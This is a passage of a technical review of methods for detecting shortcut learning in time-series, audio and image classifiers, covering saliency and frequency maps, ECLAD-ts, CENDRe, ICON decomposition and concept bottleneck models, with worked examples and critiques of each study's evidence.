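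The researchers tried this on 40 datasets and found a clear effect in 24, which they used to test a detection method. The method needs only the training data and the trained network. For each class, it averages the gradient of the training loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are, at every timestep t:

δ_t = | average of ∂loss/∂x_t over the class |

score = largest δ_t / sum of all δ_t

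If the values at five timesteps are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.6. The method reports a shortcut when the score exceeds 0.15.

It found 19 of the 24 classes with a spike and raised no false alarms in networks trained on the original data. But in the networks that had learned a spike, it also flagged 4 of the 24 classes without one. The highest score in a normal network was 0.146, which is close to the threshold. That score came from recordings with only 24 timesteps, where perfectly uniform gradients give 0.04. With 900 timesteps they give 0.001, so a fixed threshold is much easier to exceed in short recordings.

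This saliency method averages gradients over a whole class, and it works because the spike is always at the same timestep. If the spikes occurred at random times, the average gradient would spread over many timesteps, and the score would fall.

### Tones that fill the whole recording

Suppose a sensor takes 400 measurements in one second and picks up a steady 50 Hz hum. The hum affects all 400 timesteps, so a saliency map over time spreads the hum's importance across the whole recording.

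The Fourier transform rewrites a recording as a sum of steady tones. These 400 timesteps give 201 tones, at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 200 Hz, and each has its own entry, or bin. The hum fills only one bin, whereas a spike occupies one timestep but spreads evenly over all 201 bins.

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, produce frequency maps for networks that take ordinary recordings as input. They place two extra steps in front of the network. One converts the recording into frequencies, and the other converts it back unchanged. The network's output stays the same, but LRP can now apply its usual rule once more, from the timesteps to the frequencies:

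R_k = Σ_n ( c_kn / x_n ) × R_n

Here x_n is the signal at timestep n, R_n is its relevance, and c_kn is the part of x_n that frequency k contributes.

In one example, a recording has two timesteps. A constant level contributes 4 to both, and a hum contributes 1 to the first and −1 to the second, so the values are 5 and 3. A network that subtracts the second value from the first outputs 2, which depends only on the hum. The timesteps have relevances of 5 and −3, which are split between the constant level and the hum in proportion to their contributions. The constant level receives 4/5 × 5 = 4 from the first timestep and 4/3 × (−3) = −4 from the second, for a total of 0. The hum receives 1 from each, for a total of 2. The frequency map correctly assigns the whole output to the hum, which would be hard to guess from the timestep relevances alone.

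Vielhaben and colleagues computed relevance over both time and frequency for a network that classified speakers by sex from recordings of spoken digits. Relevance over time was spread fairly evenly across the loud part of the recording. The frequency map showed that the network was using a tone between 180 and 200 Hz and its multiples, which are typical of female voices. This cue is sensible for the task, but if a network relied on a hum from one recording studio, the frequency map would reveal that too.

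The benefit comes from displaying frequencies and doesn't require concepts. In *Right on Time*, Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) compute integrated gradients over time and then apply a Fourier transform to the resulting map. *Explanation Space* (2024) argues that a simpler and more general approach can replace the inspection layer. It also says the layer works only with LRP, although Vielhaben and colleagues say it also works with other saliency methods.

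Other methods hide parts of the frequency range and measure the effect on the output. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) reports that one such method, FreqRISE, needs many samples and often produces noisy maps. Another, FLEXtime, avoids both problems by learning which frequency bands matter, but it cannot show when they matter.

### Grouping timesteps into concepts

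Shortcuts can also be shapes that recur at different times. Researchers have used TCAV to test for named concepts in brain recordings and machine vibrations, but they first had to supply examples of each concept. *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) adapts ECLAD, a method for images, into ECLAD-ts, which extracts concepts from time series automatically.

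The user chooses several layers of the network. Deeper layers often have fewer timesteps, so ECLAD-ts stretches each layer's activations to the length of the recording. It then joins the activations from all the chosen layers into one list per timestep. If four layers have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, each timestep has a list of 960 numbers. The numbers from early layers represent small details, and those from later layers represent longer patterns.

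K-means clustering groups the lists from many recordings, and the centre of each group defines a concept. To mark where the concepts occur, ECLAD-ts assigns every timestep of a recording to the nearest centre, so each timestep belongs to exactly one concept, even if it contains only background.

The importance score starts with a number g, which measures how far apart the network's class scores are. With two classes, g is proportional to the absolute difference between them. ECLAD-ts calculates the gradient of g with respect to each value in the recording and adds up the gradients within the concept:

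r = sum of ∂g/∂x_t over the concept's timesteps

importance = average r for the concept / largest absolute average for any concept

Averages of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2 would give scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.25. A recording with several channels, for example from several sensors, gets a separate score for each channel.

*Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced the number g to make ECLAD faster. With g, scoring ten concepts in a network with five classes takes one evaluation per image instead of 50. ECLAD added up the absolute values of the gradients, but ECLAD-ts keeps their signs. Holzapfel and colleagues interpret a negative score to mean that the concept makes the network less sure of its answer.

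That interpretation is doubtful. A downward bump that makes the network more confident can get a negative score, because raising the values in the bump makes it shallower.

The score is also biased towards long concepts because it sums gradients instead of averaging them. A background of 360 timesteps with a gradient of 0.01 each has a total of 3.6. A bump of 40 timesteps with a gradient of 0.05 each has a total of only 2, although each of its timesteps has five times the effect.

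### Background or bump

To test ECLAD-ts, Holzapfel and colleagues created datasets with primitives, which are planted patterns that the network is meant to use. A mask records the position of each primitive. The researchers used two measures to compare the extracted concepts with the primitives.

Representation correctness measures how closely the concepts' masks match the primitives' masks. The researchers pair each concept with its closest primitive if the distance between their masks is small enough, then average the distances across the pairs. The score is the negative of this average, so a perfect score is 0. If no concept is close enough to any primitive, the score is −0.2.

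Importance correctness measures whether the paired concepts have higher importance scores than the others:

importance correctness = (average importance of paired concepts − average importance of the others) / highest importance

If two paired concepts score 1 and 0.6, and two others score 0.2 and 0, the result is (0.8 − 0.1)/1 = 0.7. Both measures assume that an accurate network uses the primitives. Holzapfel and colleagues acknowledge that such a network may use only some of them.

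In the first dataset, syntheticL2, every recording has a noisy square wave as its background, and only recordings in class 0 also contain a planted bump. The networks reached 100% validation accuracy. In a ResNet18, the background was the most important concept, scoring higher than the two concepts that matched the bump. Holzapfel and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a shortcut, because it relied mainly on whether the background was uninterrupted rather than on the bump itself.

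However, the recordings in this dataset with an uninterrupted background are exactly those with no bump. The researchers list the uninterrupted background as a second primitive, so a method scores higher on their measures when it marks this background as important. By their own design, then, the network used an intended feature.

The two rules would give different results if something other than the bump interrupted the background, such as a brief sensor failure. A network that detects the bump would predict class 1, and one that detects any interruption would predict class 0. If the intended rule is to detect the bump, the second network has learned a shortcut under Geirhos and colleagues' definition. Testing the ResNet18 on such recordings would have shown which rule it had learned, but the study doesn't include this test.

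The importance scores are also weak evidence that the network relied mainly on the background. Background also surrounds the bump in class 0, so a stretch of background alone cannot reveal the class. The network has to detect whether anything interrupts the background, which may have ranked first partly because it is longer.

The second dataset, syntheticL4, consists of noisy sine waves with an upward bump in class 0 and a downward bump in class 1. For InceptionTime, a network designed for time series, the most important concept was background without a downward bump. Holzapfel and colleagues again describe this as shortcut learning, because the network seemed to rely mainly on the downward bump. But the downward bump is an intended feature, and a network that detects only that bump can classify every recording correctly. A rule based on the upward bump would give different answers only for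 recordings with both bumps or neither, and the dataset defines no correct class for those.

ECLAD-ts found planted patterns more reliably than its competitors. In the third dataset, which has two channels with one primitive in each, only ECLAD-ts identified both the time and the channel. The earlier method MultiVISION groups the stretches of input that strongly active units can respond to. In an InceptionTime network with ten blocks, each stretch is 343 timesteps long, which can cover the entire recording.

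ConceptShap, another competing method, measures how much accuracy falls when a concept is removed. This fails when two concepts carry the same information. If the network can use either the bump or the uninterrupted background, removing one leaves accuracy at 100%, so neither looks important.

### A hand movement and a metal press

Holzapfel and colleagues also tested ECLAD-ts on two real datasets. One of them, GunPoint, tracks an actor's hand. In one class, the actor draws a replica gun, points it and puts it back. In the other, the actor makes the same movement with an empty hand. Earlier research had identified two differences that help tell the classes apart: an extra lift before the hand reaches its highest position and an overshoot when it comes down. An InceptionTime network reached 96.6% validation accuracy, and ECLAD-ts found concepts at both places.

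The second dataset, P2S, contains force measurements from a press that shapes sheet metal. The task is to distinguish normal from faulty production. Experts consider the slopes before a dip in the middle of the signal most informative. The network reached 99.7% validation accuracy, and ECLAD-ts gave the slopes typical of one class a very high score.

Holzapfel and colleagues write that these experiments reveal biases and shortcut learning, but in both cases the main concepts matched the features that experts would use. The closest thing to a problem was a misclassified P2S recording, in which the network confused a slope from one class with a slope from the other. This confusion helps explain one wrong answer, but it is an ordinary error and does not show that the network used a spurious feature.

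P2S could have provided a much better test because it contains a known spurious feature. Kraus and colleagues recorded the data with the press running at different speeds, including 80 and 225 strokes per minute, and marked the parts of the signal that change with speed as confounding. If faults are more common at one speed in the training data, a network can predict them from the speed. Kraus and colleagues report that networks trained on P2S make errors because of this confounding.

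Holzapfel and colleagues mention the different speeds but do not compare their concepts with the marked areas. The high validation accuracy does not rule out the shortcut. They could have tested for it by checking how the network classified normal and faulty parts at each speed separately.

### Choosing the number of concepts automatically

Users of ECLAD-ts have to set the number of concepts. The researchers tried 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 and chose which results to show by inspecting them. Someone searching for an unknown shortcut would not know which result to choose. *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) introduces the group's next method, which sets the number of concepts automatically.

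CENDRe first sorts the timesteps into 50 small clusters and then merges similar clusters into larger groups. To decide how many groups to keep, it uses the silhouette score. For each small cluster, a is the average distance to the others in its group, and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the score is 0.75. CENDRe tries every number of groups from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the highest average score.

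The choice of 50 starting clusters matters little. When Holzapfel and colleagues varied the number from 11 to 3,200, it explained about 2% of the variation in representation scores on four datasets. The random seed, which affects both training and extraction, explained about 70%, so two networks trained on the same data can produce noticeably different concepts.

CENDRe also locates concepts differently. ECLAD-ts marks the timesteps where units are active, although the units may be responding to something much earlier or later. CENDRe instead calculates which parts of the recording affect the concept's presence:

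similarity = 1 / (1 + distance)

presence = similarity to the timestep's own small cluster − average similarity to the other concepts' clusters

If the distance to its own cluster is 1 and the distances to two others are 4 and 9, the presence is 0.5 − (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35. CENDRe averages the presence over the concept's timesteps and computes the gradient of this average with respect to the recording. It then sets negative gradients to zero to get the concept's mask.

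Such a mask could omit a dip, because raising the signal there makes the dip shallower and the gradient negative. The study's planted shapes (a square, a triangle and a semicircle) all rise above the background, so its tests would not reveal this problem.

CENDRe makes a frequency mask by adding a virtual inspection layer and measuring how the concept's presence changes with the power of each frequency. The importance score combines this mask with the gradient of each class score. Holzapfel and colleagues say that the sign of the importance score has no meaning on its own, and they look instead for opposite signs in different classes.

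### How well CENDRe recovers planted patterns

The new synthetic recordings have 400 timesteps, and each shape covers 40. The researchers now count the absence of a shape as a primitive in every dataset, because a network can learn "no square" as easily as "square". This choice undermines the earlier claim that the syntheticL2 network learned a shortcut.

They also changed the measures. Alignment is now the share of a concept's mask that falls inside a primitive. The representation score is the average of each primitive's best alignment. The importance score averages each concept's best alignment, with more weight for more important concepts. The table shows the averages for the datasets with planted shapes.

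| Method | Representation | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| CENDRe, silhouette (default) | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| CENDRe, density-based clustering | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| CENDRe, fixed number of concepts | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| ECLAD-ts | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| MultiVISION | 0.53 | 0.72 |

CENDRe's higher importance scores are less impressive than they look, because a useless concept can also score highly under the published formula. Suppose one class contains a square and the other contains nothing. The primitive "no square" covers 360 of 400 timesteps in the first class and all 400 in the second. A concept that marked every timestep equally would have an alignment of 0.95 with this primitive, and so an importance score of 0.95. Consistent with this concern, MultiVISION beat ECLAD-ts on importance even though its concepts had no coherent pattern.

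ECLAD-ts's masks covered whole squares, while CENDRe's marked the corners more strongly. Holzapfel and colleagues suggest that the networks used only part of each shape and that CENDRe's masks showed this accurately, which they give as one plausible reason for the lower representation scores. Alternatively, the gradients may emphasise edges regardless of what the network uses. Flattening the middle of each square while leaving its corners in place would help to distinguish the two explanations.

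Some datasets contain a third shape as a confounder, which appears in 40% of one class and 60% of the other, or in half of both. CENDRe again scored higher than ECLAD-ts on importance and slightly lower on representation. But a rule based only on the third shape would be at most 60% accurate, while the intended shapes allow perfect accuracy, so the networks would have gained little accuracy from learning this shortcut. The study doesn't measure whether any network learned it. If one did, the scoring could have penalised a concept method for correctly reporting the shortcut.

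CENDRe's most useful addition is the frequency mask. The researchers made datasets in which the classes differed only in narrow frequency bands that they had planted, such as 70 to 75 Hz and 170 to 175 Hz. The time masks had no readable pattern. In one published example, one concept's frequency mask matched a planted band, while the other concept's mask mixed a planted band with frequencies near zero.

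The average scores were weaker, at 0.51 for representation and 0.79 for importance. A mask spread evenly over all 201 bins would score about 0.5 and 0.98 by the same formulas, because "this band is absent" covers almost every bin. The examples are therefore better evidence for the method than the scores are.

Frequency masks can also mislead. On Wafer, a dataset of sensor readings from semiconductor manufacturing, one concept covered nearly the whole frequency range because the signal contained a sudden step, which was easy to see over time. CENDRe can display the same concept by time or by frequency. It can also show how frequencies change during a recording, which revealed that one network used a high-frequency band only at isolated moments.

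The researchers compared ECLAD-ts and CENDRe only with other concept methods, not with saliency maps of the same networks. For CENDRe, the most relevant comparison would be a frequency saliency map, which might reveal the same bands without clustering. In both studies, the researchers also did not edit recordings to test whether the predictions depend on the main concepts.

### Vibrations from faulty bearings

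Frequency masks suit bearing data because engineers already diagnose bearing faults from vibration frequencies. Holzapfel and colleagues applied CENDRe to the CWRU dataset, which contains vibrations from healthy bearings and from bearings with faults in three places. Two sensors took 12,000 measurements per second. Most concepts belonged to a single class. One had a sharp peak near 2,000 Hz at one sensor, and others had weaker bands around 800 to 1,000 Hz.

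The researchers say such bands help an expert judge whether the network uses appropriate frequencies. This is reasonable, but a plausible frequency may still be the wrong one. If all the examples of a fault came from one bearing, the network could identify the class from a resonance of that bearing or its mounting that has nothing to do with the fault.

The way the researchers divided the data could hide this shortcut. They cut the recordings into windows of 2,048 measurements, each overlapping the next by half, and used 80% of the data for training and 20% for validation. If they assigned the windows at random, about 96% of the validation windows would share half their measurements with at least one training window. A network could then do well on the validation data by recognising particular recordings. Testing it on bearings absent from the training data would be a better check.

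A second dataset, from Paderborn University, avoids the overlap. CENDRe found the same four frequency bands in two different network designs, at roughly 0.6 to 1.3, 2, 3.4 and 10 kHz, which lie in a range that engineers commonly use for diagnosis. The agreement suggests that the bands reflect the data rather than a peculiarity of one network, but they may still not reflect the faults, because two networks trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut.

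### Giving names to sounds

A reviewer can listen to the highlighted moments in audio, but listening to hundreds of clips takes a long time. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) use language models to summarise the clips.

Their method divides a clip into 100-millisecond segments, silences different combinations of them and records how the classifier's output changes. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, learns to predict the output from which segments were silenced. Its importance values are used to score each segment. The method then keeps the highest-scoring 10% of the clip and silences the rest.

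Six audio-language models then describe what remains. For each audio model, a text-only language model summarises the descriptions of 30 clips per class as five concepts. The method keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio models support it.

These concepts are names for sounds, and the method never examines the classifier's activations. Like the Segment Attribution Tables of Hinns and Martens, it attaches names to a saliency map, but unlike them, it doesn't require anyone to choose the names in advance.

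Bolaños and colleagues tested the method on five types of sound from AudioSet, a collection of labelled clips. They paired each type with another sound that often accompanies it, such as laughter with applause. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target clips that all contained the accompanying sound and another on clips without it. The table shows how recall changed when the accompanying sound was missing from the test clips. Recall here is the share of clips the classifier labelled correctly, calculated separately for target and non-target clips and then averaged.

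| Target and accompanying sound | Change if trained with the sound | Change if trained without it | Concept found for the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | −0.08 | +0.10 | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | −0.18 | −0.08 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car, male speech | −0.13 | −0.01 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | −0.27 | 0.00 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | +0.01 | +0.04 | None |

The first four drops in the second column were statistically significant, so Bolaños and colleagues conclude that these classifiers had learned shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the accompanying sounds but described the wind only as a continuous sound. Its explanation of the dog classifier did not include a clock, and that classifier had apparently not learned the clock shortcut.

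In the third column, the classifier trained without wind also did worse on bird clips without wind, so nearly half of the 0.18 drop may reflect harder clips. The classifier trained without laughter did better on applause clips without laughter, so the 0.08 drop probably understates the shortcut.

Comparing the two sets of test clips comes closer to an intervention than anything in the ECLAD-ts or CENDRe studies, but the sets may differ in more than the accompanying sound. A more direct test would be to mix laughter into applause clips that lack it and into clips of other sounds.

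Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, meaning that the method never named the accompanying sound when the classifier had not learned to use it. But for the applause classifier trained without laughter, the method named "Beep", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion". The researchers think the beeps were abruptly cut music and the explosions were misidentified applause. They suggest that concepts like "Beep" and "Crowd Noise" could reveal unexpected shortcuts, but they did not test this. A reviewer who didn't know whether the classifier had learned a shortcut would have to investigate all three concepts.

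Requiring agreement between models can also remove a correct name. Of the six models, only Audio Flamingo Next identified the wind, so the final list contained just "Continuous Sound". A reviewer could still recognise the wind by listening to the clips.

A more serious concern is that the method may partly describe the clips instead of the classifier. Laughter often overlaps with applause, so a segment that the classifier uses for its applause may also contain laughter. The language model also has instructions to prefer concepts that occur in only one class, which favours any sound that accompanies only that class. The dog classifier provides some reassurance, because its training clips contained clocks and the method did not name them. But a ticking clock may be quieter than laughter, or harder for the audio models to recognise.

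A fairer control would be to apply the method to the applause classifier trained without laughter, using clips that contain laughter. If "Laughter" still appeared among the concepts, the name would reflect the content of the clips more than what the classifier had learned.

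## A concept the network encodes is not always one it uses

Explanations taken from a network's activations can also describe the data instead of the classifier. Researchers often test whether a layer encodes a concept by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the layer holds information about the concept, but the network may not use that information for its predictions.

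Decodability, sensitivity and reliance are easy to confuse. A concept is decodable if a probe can predict it from a layer's activations. The output is sensitive to the concept if moving those activations slightly along the concept's vector changes the class score, which is what TCAV tests. The network relies on the concept if changing only that concept in the input changes the prediction, which is what the spurious score measures.

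### Reading a patient's sex from a scanner tag

Suppose a network predicts heart disease from chest X-rays using only a scanner tag. Half the patients are men, and the tag appears on 90% of the men's X-rays and 10% of the women's. One unit in the last hidden layer outputs 1 when the tag is present and 0 when it is absent, and the disease score is twice that output.

A probe that predicts "man" whenever the unit is 1 is right for 90% of patients. But if the patient's sex changes and the tag stays the same, neither the unit nor the disease score changes, so the network does not rely on sex even though a probe can decode it.

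TCAV would lead to the same mistake. The unit averages 0.9 for men and 0.1 for women, so the vector for "man" points towards higher values of the unit. Moving in that direction always raises the disease score, so "man" gets a TCAV score of 1, even though the vector labelled "man" represents the tag.

The probe's accuracy also depends on which X-rays the analyst uses. It would fall to 50% on X-rays where the tag is equally common in both sexes, even though the network is the same.

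Suppose the layer has a second unit that detects sex from anatomy, but the disease score does not depend on it. A probe could recover sex perfectly from any set of X-rays. The network encodes sex, but changing the patient's sex would not change the prediction.

A network may also use a concept that a probe fails to detect. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) cites research on vision transformers that count objects, in which information could affect the output before a linear probe could easily read it.

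Holding the tag constant can reveal that the probe relies on it. Of the X-rays with the tag, 90% show men, and the probe does no better on them than it would by always answering "man". This works for one or two suspected features, but ten yes-or-no features would divide the X-rays into 1,024 groups, most of them nearly empty.

### Assessing many concepts together

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) uses regression to separate correlated concepts without dividing the data into groups. The method measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts. The analyst supplies images labelled for every concept and for the outcome, such as a disease. The outcome must be included because a network that recognises the disease correctly will also have activations that correlate with anything that accompanies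 the disease.

ICON first uses partial least squares to find a weighted combination of concepts and a weighted combination of units that vary together as strongly as possible. It then subtracts what this pair explains and finds the next pair, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance. The unit combinations are uncorrelated, so their variances can be added.

The method then divides the explained variance of each unit combination among the concepts. It ranks the concepts by their squared weights and adds them to a regression one at a time:

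credit for a concept = variance explained with it and all higher-ranked concepts − variance explained with the higher-ranked concepts alone

Adding up the credits over all the pairs, and dividing by the layer's total variance, gives each concept's share:

sum of the concepts' shares + outcome's share + unexplained share = 1

In the scanner example, sex and the tag have a correlation of 0.8. If we ignore the disease label, sex alone would explain 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the tag unit, and the tag alone would explain all of it. ICON ranks the tag first and gives it 100%, leaving nothing for sex.

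This works only if someone has labelled the tags. Without those labels, ICON would attribute 64% to sex, a false alarm, and leave the other 36% unexplained. The analyst could at least tell from the unexplained share that the list might be incomplete. But as Rane and colleagues acknowledge, that share does not identify the missing concept, and it also includes concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly.

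The ranking can also understate how much a network relies on a concept. Suppose another network's score is 1 × tag + 0.9 × sex, with both features scaled to a variance of 1 and the same correlation of 0.8. ICON would attribute 91% of the score's variance to the tag and only 9% to sex, although their effects are almost equal. Correlations alone don't determine how to divide the variance that concepts share, and Rane and colleagues assign it to the strongest concept to reduce false alarms.

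The researchers first tested ICON on simulated images of coloured shapes. Of 100 candidate concepts, only 15 influenced the images. They trained 90 networks and calculated each concept's true share of a layer's variance from the known rules behind the images. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement.

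In the two hidden layers tested, ICON's average errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, which is a single number, an ordinary regression method did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. The comparison favours ICON over probes and TCAV because the true answer is a share of variance, which their scores don't measure.

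The scores for irrelevant concepts are better evidence. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the probe's scores for the irrelevant ones grew 8 to 12 times, while ICON's grew by at most 1.2 times. ICON needed only about 250 labelled images for its error to level off, while the closest alternative needed about 5,000 to do as well.

### From skin photographs to brain scans

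The researchers then planted a black circle, as Pahde and colleagues had done, in 0% to 90% of the melanoma photographs in ISIC2019 and trained a VGG16 network on each version. ICON's score for the circle at the output rose from about 0% to 43% of the total for all the listed artefacts and diagnoses. The accuracy the networks gained from the circle rose to 7 percentage points.

The test for false alarms used the network trained without the circle and test photographs in which the circle appeared increasingly often with melanoma. ICON's score for the circle was below 1% in the last two layers, while the probe's reached 12%. TCAV scores also stayed high, even with pattern-based vectors, which cannot separate two concepts that occur together.

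The researchers treat zero as the correct answer here because the network could not have learned the circle. The circle's true effect may not be exactly zero, since an unfamiliar edit can disturb a prediction, as the patches did in Nauta and colleagues' retrained network.

A large share in a hidden layer shows only that the network encodes a concept there, so Rane and colleagues follow the shares from layer to layer. Both the clean network and one trained with circles on 40% of the melanomas encoded the circle in their early layers. The circle's share faded before the output in the clean network but stayed large to the end in the other.

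The method also revealed a likely shortcut that nobody had planted. A network predicted binge drinking from brain scans of middle-aged and older people with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed more of the output to sex than to any other concept, and drinking explained almost nothing more. The probe also gave high scores to drinking, body mass index and past addiction, so its scores left it unclear whether the network had found any real sign of drinking.

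When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on a subsample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, a loss of two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Some of the loss may come from training on fewer scans, but the result fits ICON's explanation well.

A second network estimated people's ages from brain scans with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to the other 30 concepts combined, leaving 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status first among the concepts other than age, probably because older people are more likely to have retired.

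The researchers checked the highest-ranked concepts in two ways. They compared the network's error on unusual and ordinary groups of people, and tested whether the estimate still depended on a concept after accounting for age and the other concepts checked. The table shows six of the eight concepts they tested.

| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | Change in error, years | Dependence beyond age |
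|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 0.4% | 0.001 | Not testable | Yes |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | 0.082 | +0.010 | Yes |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.1% | 0.007 | −0.031 | Yes |
| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 | Not testable | No |
| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 | −0.002 | No |
| Household income | 0.0% | 0.072 | +0.024 | No |

None of the changes in error was statistically significant. The three concepts that passed the dependence test were the ones ICON had ranked highest after age, although their shares were tiny. Both the test and ICON rely on associations in existing scans, so neither measures how the prediction responds when a concept is changed. Rane and colleagues recommend following ICON with targeted tests.

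Like ICON's unexplained share, a drop in the importance of every legitimate concept can suggest that a network uses something missing from the list, but it doesn't identify what. *Hide and Seek* (2026) introduces a method that measures a concept's importance by hiding it. The paper tests the method on classifiers trained on two image collections with a planted shortcut at rates from 0% to 100%. The more the classifiers' accuracy depended on the shortcut, the less importance the method gave to the real concepts, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82.

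### The same pattern in a biased and an unbiased network

Concept extraction can supply candidates that nobody listed, but a network may also encode an extracted pattern without using it. *Representation Is Not Reliance* (Gröbner, Arnold and Clement, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tests this by comparing networks trained with and without a shortcut.

The researchers began with a network that had learned a shortcut, extracted candidate patterns automatically and traced them through the layers. The patterns predicted the label on data with the original bias, but less well when the bias changed. The researchers then used the same example regions to look for these patterns in a network trained without the bias.

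The patterns were still distinct and spatially coherent in the unbiased network. When the researchers restored the biased mix of images, the patterns correlated with the label there too. A reviewer who found such a pattern in the activations and saw that it predicted the label therefore could not tell whether the network had learned the shortcut.

To test whether the network relied on the cue, the researchers weakened the image regions that carried it, and this changed how much the predictions depended on it. They could trace the patterns through most layers, but these faded in the final stage, where the network pools spatial detail before classifying. An analyst who examines only that stage could miss a cue that is easy to locate in earlier layers.

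*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) compares how much a vision transformer relies on a concept with how often the concept appears with the class. The method marks a concept as spurious if the network relies on it even though it rarely appears with the class in unbiased data. It marks a concept as non-discriminative if the concept often appears with the class but the network doesn't rely on it. The method found spurious concepts for "hummingbird" and "freight car", two of the classes with harmful features in *Spurious Features Everywhere*.

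This rule depends on having suitable unbiased data. For example, the basketball jerseys that ACE found would probably count as a legitimate feature, because they appear with basketball in most realistic datasets.

### Networks that must predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is designed to make its predictions depend on named concepts. In a bird classifier, for example, one network scores a fixed list of concepts, such as "black bill" and "yellow belly", and another, often much smaller, predicts the species from those scores alone. However, the score for "black bill" can still depend on parts of the image other than the bill.

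In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) removed the bill from a photograph of a bird, and the concept network still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. For two of these concepts, it did so even when the whole head was missing. The training labels record which concepts a bird has but not where they are, so the network can learn to infer one feature from another.

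To study the effect of correlation, the researchers generated pictures with two to four objects of six possible shapes. In each training set, two of the shapes appeared only together. The researchers then tested how well the networks detected each shape in pictures where the shapes were uncorrelated.

| Shapes that always appeared together | Accuracy for the first | Accuracy for the second |
|---|---|---|
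| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% |
| Sphere and cylinder | 71.7% | 70.9% |
| Cone and torus | 67.2% | 77.5% |

The 44% for cubes is the accuracy expected of a detector that reports a cube whenever a torus is present, if test pictures contain two, three or four different shapes equally often, in random combinations. On the same assumption, a detector that responds when either a sphere or a cylinder is present, or only when both are, is right about 72% of the time for each shape. The networks seem to have learned one shape in some pairs and a mixture of the two in others.

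Such a perfect correlation is rare in real data. With the full training set, accuracy for the icosphere fell only when its correlation with the torus reached about 0.9, but with fewer training pictures, accuracy fell at lower correlations. In the bird photographs, the networks predicted strongly correlated concepts less accurately when only one of the pair was present.

The results for traffic signs were more confusing. The numerals 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.64, and the accuracy comparison suggested that the detector for 2 was the unreliable one. But removing the 1 from a sign barely changed either score, while removing the 2 changed both. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that other correlated features were involved, which comparing two concepts at a time cannot reveal.

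A bottleneck can therefore make a shortcut harder to see. If a melanoma network's detector for "irregular border" responds to rulers, the explanation will list the medical sign but not the ruler. A concept score expressed as a degree of confidence can also give the class predictor information beyond whether the concept is present, according to earlier findings cited by Heidemann and colleagues.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* describes how models can reach high accuracy with poor concepts even when their designers supply, in advance, the rule that turns concepts into predictions. For example, suppose a car must brake if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and its training labels record only whether it should brake. A network that swaps the two concepts would always brake correctly, but its explanations would be wrong whenever only one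 of the two was present.

In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to tie each concept to a region of the image. Their network produces a map for each concept, combines the maps with a summary of the whole image to score the concepts, and predicts the class from those scores. It also makes a class map by adding up the concept maps, each weighted by how much its concept counts towards that class.

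On RIVAL-10, a collection of photographs with outlined attributes, SL-CBM predicted concepts with 90.2% accuracy, against 85.7% for CSS, an earlier bottleneck model. In SL-CBM's maps, 44.6% of the highlighted area fell inside the correct outline, against 39.3% for CSS. However, the overlap between map and outline, as a share of the area covered by either, was slightly lower for SL-CBM, at 16.2% against 17.1%. These figures also depend partly on whether the images were classified correctly, and the CSS maps came from Grad-CAM, so the comparison is partly between two ways of making maps.

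SL-CBM's training rewards correct classes, correct concepts and compact maps, but not correctly placed maps. A detector for "yellow belly" could learn to use a yellow breast instead, so editing the image, as Heidemann and colleagues did with the bill, is still the more direct test.

### Removing a cue from the image or from a layer

When researchers remove a feature from the activations instead of the image, the result can depend heavily on the layer they choose. Wang and Lu measured this with pairs of images that were identical except that one lacked a cue, such as the water behind a bird. They ran both images through a network. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the original image's activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free image and ran the remaining layers.

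They compared the effect of this replacement with the effect of removing the cue from the image:

share withdrawn = (score with the cue − score after the replacement) / (score with the cue − score without the cue)

Suppose a "waterbird" score is 8 with water and 3 without it, a difference of 5. If replacing the activations at an early layer lowers the score from 8 to 3.5, it removes 4.5/5, or 0.9, of that difference. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 7.5, it removes 0.1 of the difference.

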